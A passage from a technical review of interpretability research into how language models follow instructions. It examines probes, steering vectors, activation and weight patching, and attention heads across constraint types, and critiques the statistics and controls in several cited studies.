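The team's last measure compares the probes' directions across constraint types. It uses projection weighted canonical correlation analysis (PWCCA), which Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018) introduced in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*. They developed it to compare whole layers of separately trained networks and found, for example, that the later layers of image classifiers trained on true labels were more similar to each other than those of classifiers that had memorised random labels.

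Canonical correlation analysis takes two sets of measurements on the same examples. It finds the weighted sum of each set for which the two sums correlate most strongly, and records the correlation as ρ₁. It then looks for the next-best pair, uncorrelated with the first, and continues until one set has no directions left. Many of the later correlations may concern directions that matter little to the network, so a plain average can understate the similarity. PWCCA therefore gives more weight to directions that account for more of the original activations:

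similarity = α₁ρ₁ + α₂ρ₂ + … + α_cρ_c,

where the weights α add up to 1. The result runs from 0 to 1.

Rocchetti and Ferrara pooled test activations from all nine types, taking each type's activations from the layer and token positions where its linear probe did best. They then used iterative nullspace projection to find the directions that carried each type's adherence signal. For each pair of types, they projected the whole pool onto each type's directions and computed the similarity of the two projections. A clustering algorithm then built a tree for each model from the distances (1 minus similarity).

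No two types were very close in any model. The main groups in the trees were:

| Model | Groups |
|---|---|
| Gemma | Term inclusion, term exclusion, topic, toxicity / character count, word count, JSON, register, sentiment |
| Llama | Character count / register, JSON, term inclusion, topic / toxicity, term exclusion, sentiment, word count |
| Qwen | Term exclusion, toxicity / register, topic / term inclusion, sentiment / character count, word count, JSON |

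The team see recurring skill categories here, such as term exclusion with toxicity and the structural constraints with one another. The second of these doesn't hold in Llama, where character count, word count and JSON are in three different groups. Term exclusion and toxicity are the only pair that stays together in all three models, and chance alone would produce about that many. Of the 36 possible pairs, 16 share a group in Gemma, 12 in Llama and 6 in Qwen. If the labels in each tree were shuffled, the expected number of pairs that share a group in all three would be

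36 × (16/36) × (12/36) × (6/36) ≈ 0.9.

The trees are therefore better evidence that the models differ from one another than that they have common skill categories.

The similarity values are also hard to interpret on their own. PWCCA measures how the data vary, and two perpendicular directions can carry almost the same information, so orthogonal subspaces need not have a similarity of 0, although the team describe 0 as meaning orthogonal subspaces. In the earlier example with activations (s + n + e, n/10), the two axes are perpendicular, but both numbers depend strongly on formality, n. The correlation between the numbers and the PWCCA similarity of the axes are both about 0.94.

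Unrelated activations can also look similar by chance. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that common similarity measures are above zero even for unrelated activations, by an amount that grows with the number of dimensions and shrinks with the number of examples. For example, two unrelated sets of 100 directions measured on 1,001 examples have an average squared canonical correlation of 100/1,000 = 0.1, which corresponds to correlations of about 0.3. They propose shuffling the examples in one set many times and comparing the real score with the shuffled ones. When they applied this test to earlier claims that large networks converge on similar representations, most of the convergence disappeared for global measures but not for measures of which examples are close neighbours.

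Shuffling would not be enough for the nine-constraint study, because both projections come from the same activations. Even random directions would give similar projections if most of the variation in the pool lies along a few directions. A fairer baseline would use random sets with as many directions as each constraint type has. Chance similarity makes the types look closer than they are, so the lack of a baseline doesn't undermine the finding that they are far apart. But it could affect the trees, because types with more directions would tend to look more similar to all the others.

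The team list pooling activations from different layers as a further limitation. Later layers can rotate or transform what earlier layers wrote, so a direction from layer 8 may mean something else at layer 20. The team reply that layers mostly add to a common residual stream, that their method captures the main directions of variance, and that the trees group related types even when their best layers are far apart. The second reply is doubtful, because iterative nullspace projection looks for directions that predict a label, and the activations may vary very little along them. The third depends on the groupings being meaningful, which the comparison across models does not support. Misalignment also biases the results towards the team's conclusion, because directions that don't match across layers will look distinct, and removing them will do little to another type's probe.

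### Scale and coordination

Rocchetti and Ferrara also consider whether larger models might develop a more general mechanism. Their probes found a clearer signal in Llama than in the smaller models, which they describe in one part of the paper as abstract. In their limitations, however, they attribute it to better organisation of separate skills and less interference from general language modelling, rather than to a more unified or abstract mechanism. They tested one model per size, each from a different family, so their data are consistent with both interpretations and can't be used to separate the effect of size from that of training.

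They also acknowledge that nine constraint types are a small sample of what people ask for, and that every prompt contained only one constraint. The experiments therefore don't show how the skills interact when a model has to satisfy several constraints at once, as in a request for a formal email of under 50 words without the word "meeting". They call the work primarily diagnostic and suggest that other researchers could turn the directions from this study into steering vectors.

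The experiments so far do not measure coordination. Prompts with several constraints would test it more directly. The probes test for signs of adherence to each constraint type, while coordination implies that some part of the model selects which skill to apply. Weak transfer between adherence probes doesn't rule out such a part. Under the selector hypothesis, it operates at an early stage common to all constraint types.

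## Steering and patching: testing whether the model uses the representation

Rocchetti and Ferrara's models only processed existing text, so their experiments could not show whether a model generating text uses what the probes detect. Steering and activation patching can test this because the researcher changes the model's activations and compares the output with that of an unmodified run.

### One vector per constraint

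In *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, a team at ETH Zürich and Microsoft Research steered models towards constraints on format, length and the use of particular words. To build a vector for JSON format, they paired each request with a copy that also contained the constraint, such as "Describe a fox" and "Describe a fox as a JSON object". They recorded the activation at the last token of each prompt and averaged the differences over N requests:

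v = (1/N) Σᵢ (hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ), with u = v/‖v‖,

where hᵢ⁺ is the activation with the constraint and hᵢ the activation without it. Averaging over many requests cancels most of what is specific to foxes. The team then added a multiple of u to the activations during generation:

h′ = h + c·u.

Unlike the adherence directions described earlier, this difference in means separates prompts with a constraint from prompts without one. It therefore captures how the model represents the constraint, whether or not the model would comply.

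For format constraints, the team chose the size of the change separately for each activation:

c = z − u·h,

where z is the average of u·hᵢ⁺. Since u has length 1, the edited activation satisfies u·h′ = u·h + c = z. The edit therefore sets the component along u to its typical value for prompts with the constraint. If that value is 5, an activation at 1 moves by 4, and one already at 4.8 moves by only 0.2. The team made this change at a single layer but at every token position, because models tend to drift away from an instruction as they write. They chose the layer using separate prompts, and left the model unsteered for any constraint where no layer helped.

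They tested the instruction-tuned versions of Phi-3 Mini, Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B on 163 IFEval prompts about format, which included capitalisation and the language of the response. When they deleted the written constraint from the prompt, the models satisfied it about 10% of the time by accident, for instance by writing a sentence without commas. Steering raised this to about 30%, a statistically significant gain in all four models. With the constraint written in the prompt, the models already followed it between 60% and 90% of the time. Steering noticeably improved this in two models, but only the gain in Phi-3 was significant at the 1% level.

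The first result is good evidence that the models can use the information in these vectors, since nothing in the prompt mentioned the constraint. But 30% is far below what the written constraint achieves, so the vectors carry only part of what the model gets from the text. Averaging explains some of the gap. Steering worked poorly for the constraint that asks the model to end with a particular sentence. That sentence differs from prompt to prompt, so a vector averaged over those prompts can't specify which one to write.

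To see what the vectors contain, the team multiplied them by the matrix that turns a model's final activations into a score for each token. In Phi-3, the JSON vector gave high scores to "{" and "json", and the vector for capital letters gave high scores to fragments such as "PRO" and "TH". The Urdu vector gave high scores to "Islam" and "Pakistan". An Urdu response would rarely contain these words in Latin letters, so the vector contains associations with Urdu, not just the next token to write.

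The JSON vector is harder to interpret. A model that has just written "{" will probably continue with JSON, so the vector may work largely by making that first token more likely. As with Heo and colleagues' direction, giving the unmodified model the same first token would test this.

### Length and particular words

Building a separate vector for every possible length would be impractical, so the team built one vector for brevity from prompts such as "The answer should be brief". When asked for a film plot, Phi-3 wrote 324 words with no steering, 81 with the vector at a weight of 20, and 23 at a weight of 40.

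The same vector, at a weight of 20, significantly improved adherence to written maximums ranging from one to five sentences, on 200 requests. It therefore transferred from a vague constraint on length to more precise ones. However, the vector could have raised adherence just by making responses shorter, without affecting how the model represents the number in the prompt. Exact lengths are a better test because a response can also fail by being too short, and the reported results for those were also positive.

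For instructions about particular words, the team computed a separate vector for each word from 20 examples. Adding the vector made models include the word more often, although none of these gains was significant at the 1% level. For forbidden words, the team first built vectors from prompts such as "ensure the word 'step' does not appear in the answer", but these vectors favoured the words they were supposed to suppress. Only the constrained prompt mentions "step", so the difference between it and the unconstrained prompt includes the mention of the word.

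The team solved this by subtracting the vector for including the word. This significantly reduced the use of forbidden words in three of four comparisons (two models, each with and without the written constraint). The method controls the output effectively, but it is weak evidence about how models obey an instruction like "do not use the word 'step'", because it would suppress the word even in a model that never represented the prohibition.

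### What separate vectors show about a shared mechanism

Each of these vectors comes from one constraint, or for brevity, from a few similar ones. If the JSON and lowercase vectors both work, the model has a usable representation of each constraint, but the two representations may have nothing in common. The team computed every vector with the same procedure, but this isn't evidence that the model represents the constraints in a shared way. Heo and colleagues came closer to testing for a common direction when they used one direction for five constraint types, but the gains were small.

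Steering for two constraints at once gives some indirect evidence about how the model represents them. Steering Phi-3 for format and length together, and for lowercase letters together with a forbidden word, improved adherence to both constraints in each pair. This would be difficult if the model represented the two constraints only as different amounts along one direction, because moving along that direction can't set them independently. The result is compatible with separate circuits or with a shared selector that can hold more than one constraint.

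The experiment can't distinguish between those two possibilities, because the team added each vector at the layer where it worked best alone. They avoided merging the vectors at one layer because earlier researchers had found that this mostly fails. If merging also failed for constraints, the cause could be that the vectors compete for a common selector, or just that their sum pushes the activation too far from its usual range.

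The team also took vectors from the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B and added them to the base versions. Both base models then followed format constraints better, whether or not the prompt stated the constraint. In the 2B model, the tuned model's vectors worked better than vectors computed from the base model. The brevity vector from the tuned 9B model also shortened the base model's responses.

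The base models must therefore already be able to turn such a vector into JSON or a short answer. This supports the view that tuning mostly connects existing skills to the phrases that request them. It doesn't show whether those connections share a common stage, because each vector was specific to one constraint.

### Copying an instruction between runs

Unlike a steering vector, which averages over many prompts, patching uses the activation from a single prompt, so it can test whether the model stores an instruction at a particular place. *Patches of Nonlinearity* looked for such a place in OLMo-2 models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. It compared three versions of each model: a base version with only pretraining, an SFT version with supervised finetuning on example responses, and a DPO version that was then trained further on pairs of better and worse responses.

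The main prompts came in contrastive pairs, which combine the same query with different instructions. For example, the correct response to "tall" is "taller" if the instruction is to give the comparative form, and "short" if it is to give the antonym. A second pair asked for an animal's typical colour or whether it can fly. The team also used four tasks, including counting objects and recognising sarcasm, from BIG-bench, a large collection of tests for language models.

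Most of these instructions set the task itself, so they are requests rather than constraints on how to present the result. The study therefore gives direct evidence about how models store requests, but it doesn't settle whether they store constraints such as "in four words" or "as a JSON object" in the same way.

Each patching experiment used two runs. In the first, the model processed the instruction followed by the query. In the second, a single filler token replaced the instruction. The team copied the activation at the instruction's last token, which was always a full stop or colon, onto the filler token at the same layer. If the model had already condensed the instruction into that activation, the second run's output should move towards the right answer even though its prompt contained no instruction.

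They measured the change mainly with the reciprocal rank, which is 1 divided by the answer's position in the model's ranking of possible next tokens. An answer in first place scores 1 and one in tenth place scores 0.1. They chose this over the answer's raw score, or logit, because a patch can raise the logit just by raising every token's score.

Some layers and pairs of layers worked much better than others. These were the largest average gains in reciprocal rank for the 1-billion-parameter models, from patching one or two layers:

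| Task | Base | SFT | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Comparative | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Animal's colour | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| Can it fly? | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

A gain of 0.14 is like moving the answer from far down the ranking to seventh place on every prompt, or to first place on 14% of them. The last token of the instruction therefore holds some usable information, but copying one or two layers is a weak substitute for giving the model the instruction. On the BIG-bench tasks, the largest gains in the SFT version of this model all rounded to zero. The evidence for a compact, sufficient representation of an instruction is much stronger for the simple word tasks than for tasks in general.

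The team also generated 200 paraphrases of each instruction and trained a linear probe to identify the task from the activation at the last token. The probe was more than 98% accurate for every task, in both the base and tuned versions. High accuracy is expected when a probe is trained to detect what the prompt asks for, and words such as "antonym" and "colour" nearly identify the task on their own.

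The comparison with the base versions does not fit the team's claim that a pretrained model can build these representations but needs instruction tuning to make them select the right circuit. In the 1-billion-parameter models, patching helped the base version at least as much as the tuned versions on all four word tasks. In the 7-billion-parameter models, the largest gains in rank were similar across the three versions, although the tuned versions gained more in logits. These comparisons are rough, because a gain in rank depends on where the answer ranked before the patch. But they and the steering results for the base versions of Gemma are hard to reconcile with a base model that can't use the representation at all.

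### Two layers together

In their most distinctive finding, the team reports that patching two layers at once often has a larger effect than the sum of the effects of patching each alone. They call this superadditivity.

A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose a later neuron receives a signal a from one layer and a signal b from another, and outputs

max(0, a + b − 1.5).

Each signal is 1 if the researcher patches its layer and 0 otherwise.

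| Layers patched | a + b | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| First only | 1 | 0 |
| Second only | 1 | 0 |
| Both | 2 | 0.5 |

If the output depends on two layers but patching either one alone has no measurable effect, a researcher who patches one layer at a time may conclude that neither matters. Many methods for finding circuits rank components by their individual effects, so they could discard both layers at the first step.

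Removal would detect this case, because taking away either signal from a normal run reduces the output from 0.5 to 0. But removal would miss the opposite case, in which the neuron outputs 1 whenever at least one signal is present. Removing either signal alone then changes nothing, while patching either one in has the full effect. To rule out a shared component for instruction following, researchers therefore need to apply both kinds of test to combinations of components.

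The published averages show that superadditivity sometimes occurs, but not that it is typical. When the base version of the 1-billion-parameter model judged whether animals can fly, patching layers 4 and 8 together gave a gain of 0.17. Neither layer alone was among the ten best options, all of which had gains of at least 0.05, so their separate gains add up to about 0.1 at most. In the same model, patching layers 6 and 7 together on the colour task gave a gain of 0.14, less than the sum of their separate gains of 0.11 and 0.10. In the DPO version, patching layers 0 and 3 together on the antonym task gave a gain of 0.07, less than either layer gave alone (0.10 and 0.11).

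The team's statistical test doesn't help to settle how common the effect is. For each of 100 prompts, they recorded 1 if the joint effect was at least the sum of the separate effects and 0 if it was smaller. Their published statistics match a comparison of the average of these values, which can't be greater than 1, with the number 50. If the inequality held on exactly half the prompts, such a comparison would give

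(0.5 − 50) / √(0.25/99) ≈ −985,

with a vanishingly small p-value. The published result for layers 3 and 7 in the DPO version on the flying task is −985. That pair of layers is one of the paper's own examples of superadditivity, and the statistic implies that the inequality held on only about half of the prompts.

Reciprocal rank is also nonlinear in the logits, so it can make additive effects look superadditive. Suppose the right answer has a logit of 0, another 90 tokens have a logit of 1 and nine have a logit of 3, so the answer is in 100th place. Each patch adds 2 to the answer's logit. One patch moves the answer to tenth place, a gain of 0.09 in reciprocal rank. Two patches move it to first place, a gain of 0.99, although their effects on the logit are additive. A superadditive effect on the logit would be stronger evidence of an interaction inside the model. The results include at least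 one such case, though the difference is small. On the sarcasm task, patching layers 13 and 14 together in the SFT version raised the answer's logit by 0.21, compared with changes of 0.19 and −0.05 separately.

The design of the experiment also makes some interaction likely, so the joint effect need not mean that two separate pieces of an instruction combine. A patch at layer 8 replaces the whole activation at the filler token, including anything a patch at layer 4 left there. The layer 4 patch can then affect the answer only through what attention heads copy from that position before layer 8. Patching both layers makes the run resemble a normal one across more layers than either patch alone.

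### Tracing paths to find a selector

Because individual effects can mislead, the team looked for a way to trace information through the model without intervening. Their method treats the model as linear for one input at a time. For example, a neuron that outputs max(0, x) leaves an input of 3 unchanged and turns an input of −2 into 0, which is the same as multiplying the first by 1 and the second by 0. If the researcher fixes these factors, the attention weights and the rescaling steps at their values for one prompt, the model becomes a sum of contributions from separate paths. Each path runs from a prompt token to the output, and at every layer it either stays at the same position or moves to another through an attention head.

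There are far too many paths to examine them all, so for each head the team followed only the token that received the most attention, and in later runs the top two or three. They kept a path if its contribution alone would rank the right answer among the top 100 tokens. Then they recorded which heads appeared in the remaining paths from the last token of the instruction.

On most of the word tasks, this token produced more high-ranking paths than other tokens. The exception was the instruction about flying, which has one sentence asking whether the animal can fly and another telling the model to print "yes" or "no". Most of its paths started from the first full stop, after the request but before the answer format. The heads involved there resembled those for the colour task, while those at the final full stop were very different. The model may therefore handle a request and a constraint on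 its answer separately, but this evidence comes from only one instruction.

The active heads were nearly the same across tasks in the earliest layers but differed in later ones. The team concluded from this that a shared early circuit builds a representation of the instruction, and that this representation then selects a different later circuit for each task (the selector hypothesis).

The evidence for selection is indirect. The paths have to produce different answers, "taller" and "short", so different heads could be active in later layers because they produce different words, whatever caused the model to use them. Similar heads in the first layers may do work that almost any text requires.

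The set of heads found active in later layers also depends on how many tokens the team followed. On the adjective tasks, they compared the active heads found by following one token with those found by following two. Of the heads in either set, 81% to 91% appeared in both in layers 0 and 1, but only 18% to 27% did in layers 4 and 5, and 24% to 48% in layers 14 and 15. The results changed less between two tokens and three. Still, a difference between tasks is weaker evidence in layers where the choice of tracing method alone changes most of the active heads.

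A researcher could test the selector directly by keeping the antonym instruction in the prompt but replacing the activation at its last token with one from a prompt that asks for the comparative. If that activation selects the circuit, the model should answer "taller" instead of "short", and the later heads should switch too. A filler token can't provide this test because it gives the patch no competing instruction to override.

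The study is also limited in scope. The team measured the rank of one answer token, so the experiments don't show how a model keeps to a constraint over several paragraphs. They tested only eight tasks, each with a clear boundary between the instruction and the query. Because of memory limits, they traced only the 1-billion-parameter models, and they note that larger ones may show more elaborate patterns.

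### Uneven results across models

Steering results from a few models may not hold for others. Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, tested steering methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters. Two of the methods use prompts with worked examples, such as several words with their antonyms, to compress a task into a vector. A function vector combines the average outputs of selected attention heads, and researchers add it to an activation. A task vector, which is a whole activation from a prompt with examples, replaces an activation in a prompt without them.

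The team used 11 tasks, including antonyms, past tenses, capital cities and translation. For each combination of model and task, they compared the vector's best accuracy with the model's accuracy when the prompt contained five worked examples. The table gives the share of combinations in which the vector recovered at least a given fraction of that accuracy:

| Method | At least 50% | At least 75% | At least 90% | 100% |
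|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vector, default settings | 47% | 37% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vector, best settings | 76% | 68% | 52% | 28% |
| Task vector | 69% | 54% | 35% | 16% |

Even with the best settings, function vectors recovered less than half of the accuracy in about a quarter of combinations. These figures are optimistic because the team searched every layer and reported the best result. They tested function vectors on 50 word pairs per task, enough to detect large failures but not small differences.

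The best layer and strength varied widely between models and tasks, and the team found no architectural feature that explained why steering worked in some models but not others. Function vectors worked better on average in instruction-tuned models than in base models, while task vectors worked worse. Model size was a somewhat better predictor for task vectors, which worked reasonably well in all seven models with at least 13 billion parameters.

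These vectors come from worked examples, so the study doesn't directly test vectors for written constraints. Its results still make it risky to generalise from the four models in the constraint-steering experiments, all of which had 9 billion parameters or fewer. When steering fails, the model may not use the representation, or the researcher may have chosen the wrong layer or strength. Da Silva and colleagues show that the second explanation is often plausible, so one failed attempt at steering is weak evidence against a shared component.

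### Controls for an intervention

Any sufficiently large change to a model's activations will change its output. Even a meaningless change can lower adherence, as it did in Heo and colleagues' experiments. The simplest control is to add a random vector of the same length as the steering vector at the same layer and token positions. The main steering results for constraints compare steered models only with unsteered ones.

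How much this matters depends on the constraint. A random vector is very unlikely to make a model write valid JSON or answer in Urdu when the prompt doesn't ask for it, so disruption alone is unlikely to explain the rise from 10% to 30%. Length limits are easier to meet by accident, because a disrupted model may stop before it exceeds five sentences. Forbidden words are also easier to avoid by accident, because a general change in wording may remove them.

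Vectors for other constraints are a more demanding control. If the JSON vector and the lowercase vector both raise adherence to a written word limit, their effect isn't specific to JSON or lowercase. The vectors may have a shared component for following instructions, or they may reflect something else that constrained prompts have in common, such as being longer. The researcher can make the second explanation less likely by adding a neutral sentence of similar length to the unconstrained prompts before computing the difference.

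**Response quality** needs a separate check because a steered model's response may satisfy the constraint but answer the request poorly. For example, a response to a request for a description of a fox in JSON could be valid JSON but consist mostly of repeated keys. In the constraint-steering study, GPT-4o wrote five yes-or-no questions about what a good response to each request should contain, then used them to grade the responses. GPT-4o was not given the constraint, so the scores measured only how well the response met the request.

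Steering lowered these scores slightly in most models when the constraint was also in the prompt. Without the written constraint, scores fell somewhat more, but by an amount comparable to the drop from adding the constraint as text. This suggests that much of the loss comes from the constraint itself, since a short answer can't cover as much as a long one. In a few cases, though, the steered models repeated themselves or wrote nonsense.

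Quality scores on the same prompts don't measure whether steering damages unrelated abilities. To test this, the researcher would apply the steering vector while the model answers arithmetic or factual questions, and score the answers regardless of format. Da Silva and colleagues cite work by Durmus and colleagues in which targeted steering had unpredictable effects and harmed general capabilities. If steering raises adherence but lowers accuracy in arithmetic, it may have changed more than the representation under study.

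A steering test for a universal mechanism would combine these controls with the left-out design used for probes. The researcher would compute a vector for each of several constraint types, average all but one, and add the average to the model's activations while it responds to prompts containing the constraint left out of the average. If the model uses a common signal that there is a condition to meet, the averaged vector should raise adherence to that constraint more than a random vector of the same length does. The prompts must state the constraint because a general signal wouldn't specify whether to write JSON or count words.

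## Shared heads, neurons and weights, and what instruction tuning changes

Attention heads, neurons and their weights produce the activations that probes read and steering vectors change. If instruction following has a universal mechanism, the same set of these components should therefore be involved whether an instruction concerns JSON, word count or tone. If such a set exists, instruction tuning may have created it or repurposed existing components.

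### How researchers build a function vector

Function vectors, one of the steering methods that Da Silva and colleagues tested, combine the outputs of a few attention heads. Todd and colleagues introduced the method in 2024 for tasks that a model infers from worked examples. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, extended it to written instructions. For a task such as antonyms, the original procedure has five steps:

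1. Give the model prompts with several examples, such as "hot → cold, tall → short", followed by a new word, and keep the prompts it completes correctly.
2. Average each head's output at the last token of those prompts.
3. Shuffle the answers, so that the examples read "hot → short, tall → cold" and no longer reveal the task.
4. In the shuffled prompts, replace one head's output with its average from step 2, and record how much the probability of the right answer rises.
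5. Rank the heads by this rise, averaged over many tasks, and keep the top 20.

The function vector for task T is then

v(T) = a(1, T) + a(2, T) + … + a(20, T),

where a(k, T) is the average output of the k-th selected head on that task. Adding v(T) to the residual stream can make a model carry out the task when the prompt contains only the new word.

The same 20 heads serve every task, and only their outputs differ. A linear probe could easily miss this kind of sharing, because the vectors for two tasks may have little in common even though the same heads produced them. The selector hypothesis would also predict this sharing. However, averaging the scores over tasks in step 5 would produce a list of 20 heads even if every task had its own circuit. The evidence that the heads are shared comes from Todd and colleagues, who found that a small set of heads scored highly across their tasks.

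### Instructions and worked examples

Davidson and colleagues tested whether an instruction such as "give the antonym" engages the same heads as a list of examples. An instruction has no answers to shuffle, so they replaced it with text that contains no information about the task. They tried token sequences about as probable as the instruction, passages from Wikipedia, and instructions for other tasks. Llama 3.1 405B wrote the instructions, inferring each task from examples. The tests used up to 50 datasets, most of them simple.

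In the best models, adding one of the resulting vectors to a prompt that contained only the query raised accuracy from below 20% to above 50%. But the heads they came from mostly differed from those that the examples engaged. The two lists of 20 heads shared 7 in Llama 3.2 3B and 4 in Llama 3.1 8B, in both the base and instruction-tuned versions.

Four shared heads is a small number, but it is more than chance would produce. Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 heads, so two random lists of 20 would share about

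20 × 20 / 1,024 ≈ 0.4

heads on average. Even if all the important heads came from the same ten layers, which contain 320 heads, the expected number would be only 1.25. "Mostly different" is therefore a fair description of the lists, while "unrelated" would be wrong.

The lists may also understate the overlap. Individual heads had smaller effects with instructions than with examples, which suggests that the effect of instructions is spread across more heads. When many heads have similar scores, a cutoff at 20 leaves out heads that matter almost as much as those it includes. But the list for instructions barely changed between short and long instructions or between the three kinds of uninformative text, so it isn't just noise.

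To find out what the different heads contribute, the team built two vectors with mismatched heads and outputs. One used the heads found with instructions and their average outputs on example prompts. The other used the heads found with examples and their average outputs on instruction prompts. Both usually worked less well than a vector with matching heads and outputs, though the first generally worked better than the second. Vectors built from unrelated or low-scoring heads did no better than adding nothing, so the heads in the mismatched vectors did carry some information about the task. Instructions may therefore engage heads that play a minor part in learning from examples.

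Adding both vectors usually worked better than adding either alone. The team took this as evidence that the two contain complementary information. But in some models, adding the same vector twice worked about as well, so part of the benefit must come from a larger change in a similar direction.

### Heads that name the task

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, looked for common parts by converting each head's output into token scores, as the constraint-steering team did with its vectors, and reading off the ten highest-scoring tokens. For the prompt "The capital city of Japan is", one head in layer 16 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct gave high scores to "cities" and "towns". It gave high scores to similar tokens for a prompt that conveyed the task only through examples, such as "England: London; Korea: Seoul; Japan:".

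The team called such heads lexical task heads. A head qualified for a task if, for at least 10% of the prompts in one style, at least one of its top ten tokens was on a list of words describing that task. They found the heads separately for instructions and examples, using prompts the model answered correctly. Across 17 simple tasks, the two styles shared 73% of these heads on average.

A head that outputs "cities" may only reflect the many city names in the examples, so the team tested whether the model uses these outputs. They averaged the heads' outputs over many prompts, multiplied the average by a chosen factor and copied the result into prompts that contained only a country, such as "Japan:". Outputs from instructions and from examples raised accuracy by similar amounts. Outputs from a related task, naming a country's currency, did not have the same effect, even though the two tasks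 share some heads. The effect varied widely by task, recovering about 10% to 90% of performance.

These heads may also explain some failures. Their outputs were stronger on prompts the model answered correctly, and boosting them corrected some of its wrong answers. In one experiment, the model had to pick a number from a list after seeing examples. When every example picked the even number and its position varied, accuracy was 94%. When the even number also came first in every example, accuracy on lists with an odd first number fell to 0%. The heads for "even" weakened and those for "first" strengthened.

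The repairs are weaker evidence about how the model normally works than they appear, because the team could scale the outputs beyond their usual strength. They show that a stronger signal can fix a failing prompt, but not that a weak signal caused every failure.

### Whether the two studies conflict

Both studies examined Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and their headline results seem to contradict each other. They chose their heads by different criteria:

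| | Davidson and colleagues | Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Criterion for a head | Raises the probability of the right answer | Output decodes to words that describe the task |
| Heads compared | 20 per prompt style, chosen by average effect over many tasks | All that pass the threshold, chosen for each task |
| Overlap between instructions and examples | 4 of 20 | 73% on average |

Yang and colleagues compared the lexical task heads with the 20 function-vector heads and found little overlap. The studies therefore describe different parts of the model, and both results can be true. A model may use one set of heads that depends on how the prompt presents the task and another that doesn't. Davidson and colleagues' conclusion is also limited to function vectors, and they say they can't prove that no common representation exists.

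Some of the difference comes from the criteria. Looking for the same words in both prompt styles favours heads that do the same thing in both. Averaging over tasks is instead biased against specialised heads, because a head that outputs "cities" may matter a lot for capitals and hardly at all for past tenses. Davidson and colleagues also patched one head at a time, which can miss heads that work only in combination, while Yang and colleagues patched a whole set at once.

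Neither result shows that different constraint types share a mechanism. A model might use the same heads for two ways of asking for JSON, such as "Describe a fox as a JSON object" and a prompt that shows three animals described in JSON, but entirely different heads for a four-word limit. Yang and colleagues found that similar tasks shared many heads, while unrelated tasks often used different ones. Almost all the tasks in both studies are also requests that can be answered in a single word, such as naming a capital.

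One experiment with code comes closer to testing a constraint. The team identified heads whose outputs decoded to "Python" and boosted them while the model completed JavaScript problems. At moderate strength, the model switched to Python 90% of the time, although in one published example it wrote the Python inside JavaScript comments. At higher strength, it repeated the word "Python" instead of writing code.

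The output of the same layer 9 head decoded to "Python" on Python problems and to "JavaScript" on JavaScript problems. The layer 16 head that outputs "cities" for capitals outputs "companies" when the task is to name a product's maker. Different tasks therefore use the same heads, but each head's output depends on the task. To extend the finding to constraint types, researchers would have to find a head that outputs something like "JSON" for one constraint and "short" for another, then show that removing it reduces adherence to both.

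### Copying weights from a tuned model

An attention head can be essential to a behaviour even if training did not encode the behaviour in that head's weights. It may only collect signals from many earlier neurons. *Weight Patching* tries to separate these two roles by copying weights instead of activations. It compares a base model with an instruction-tuned version of the same architecture, so every head and neuron in one has a counterpart in the other.

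The method first needs a measure of whether the model has registered the instruction. For each constraint type, the team computed a steering vector v from the tuned model, in the same way as in the constraint-steering experiments. They chose the layer where adding v to the base model recovered the most adherence, and then tested one component at a time:

1. Run the base and tuned models on the same prompt, and record how similar each model's activation at the chosen layer is to v.
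2. Copy one component's weights from the tuned model into the base model, leaving all its other weights unchanged.
3. Run the patched base model on the same prompt and record the similarity again.

With F for this similarity, the score is

recovery = [F(patched) − F(base)] / [F(tuned) − F(base)].

If the similarity is 0.2 in the base model, 0.6 in the tuned model and 0.3 after patching, the component recovers (0.3 − 0.2) / (0.6 − 0.2) = 25% of the gap. Recovering an internal state doesn't guarantee that the model follows the instruction, so the team also measured adherence when they removed or restored groups of components.

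For a neuron, the team copied all the weights that determine when it activates and what it outputs. For an attention head, they copied only the output weights and the query weights, which help determine which tokens the head attends to. They could not assign key and value weights to a single head because several heads share them in many models. Keys are matched against a head's queries, and values carry the information the head reads from each token. If tuning mainly changed the keys and values of instruction words, this method would not attribute the effect to any head.

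Testing every neuron in Llama 3.2 3B took about 25 hours, and the 13-billion-parameter model took 20 days. The team therefore also used an estimate that multiplies each weight's change during tuning by the gradient, the rate at which F changes with that weight:

change in F ≈ Σ (tuned weight − base weight) × gradient.

Computing the estimate took between 5 and 28 seconds. In the 3B model, 80% of the 1,000 highest-ranked neurons matched those from exact patching, but only about half did in the two larger models. The estimate is useful for finding candidates, which then need an exact test.

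### A hierarchy with different parts

The team studied six constraint types from IFEval: avoiding commas, including a title, writing several sections, putting the response in quotation marks, highlighting a number of sections, and writing in English capitals. For the capitals constraint, copying weights pointed mainly to neurons in early layers, whereas copying activations from the tuned model, with the prompt unchanged, pointed to attention heads in the middle layers.

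To explain this, the team proposed a three-stage hierarchy in which early neurons create the instruction signal, middle-layer heads collect and route it, and later neurons turn it into output. In support, removing a few middle-layer heads sharply reduced adherence, but restoring only those heads to the base model recovered little, while restoring the early neurons recovered much more. The important heads also attended more to the instruction's tokens than the same heads did in the base model.

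As a further check, the team traced the early neurons that feed into the 20 most important heads and compared them with the neurons that weight patching had found. The average overlap was about 35% in each of the three Llama models. The two methods are not fully independent, so some overlap would be expected anyway, because both favour neurons whose weight changes move the activation towards v.

The hierarchy was similar for all six constraint types, but the highest-ranked heads and neurons had limited overlap. Restoring the top 2,000 early neurons for one constraint usually improved adherence to that constraint most, with smaller gains for others. The team concluded that the constraints share a common template but that the model uses partly different components for each.

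This is the most direct evidence so far on whether constraint types share weights, and it counts against a single set of neurons that accounts for most of instruction following. It is weaker evidence against a smaller shared component. Suppose 500 neurons each recover 0.1% of the gap for all six constraints, while each constraint has 2,000 neurons of its own that each recover 0.2%. None of the shared neurons would appear in any constraint's top 2,000, although together they would recover half of the gap if their effects added up. The partial gains on other constraints are compatible with this kind of arrangement.

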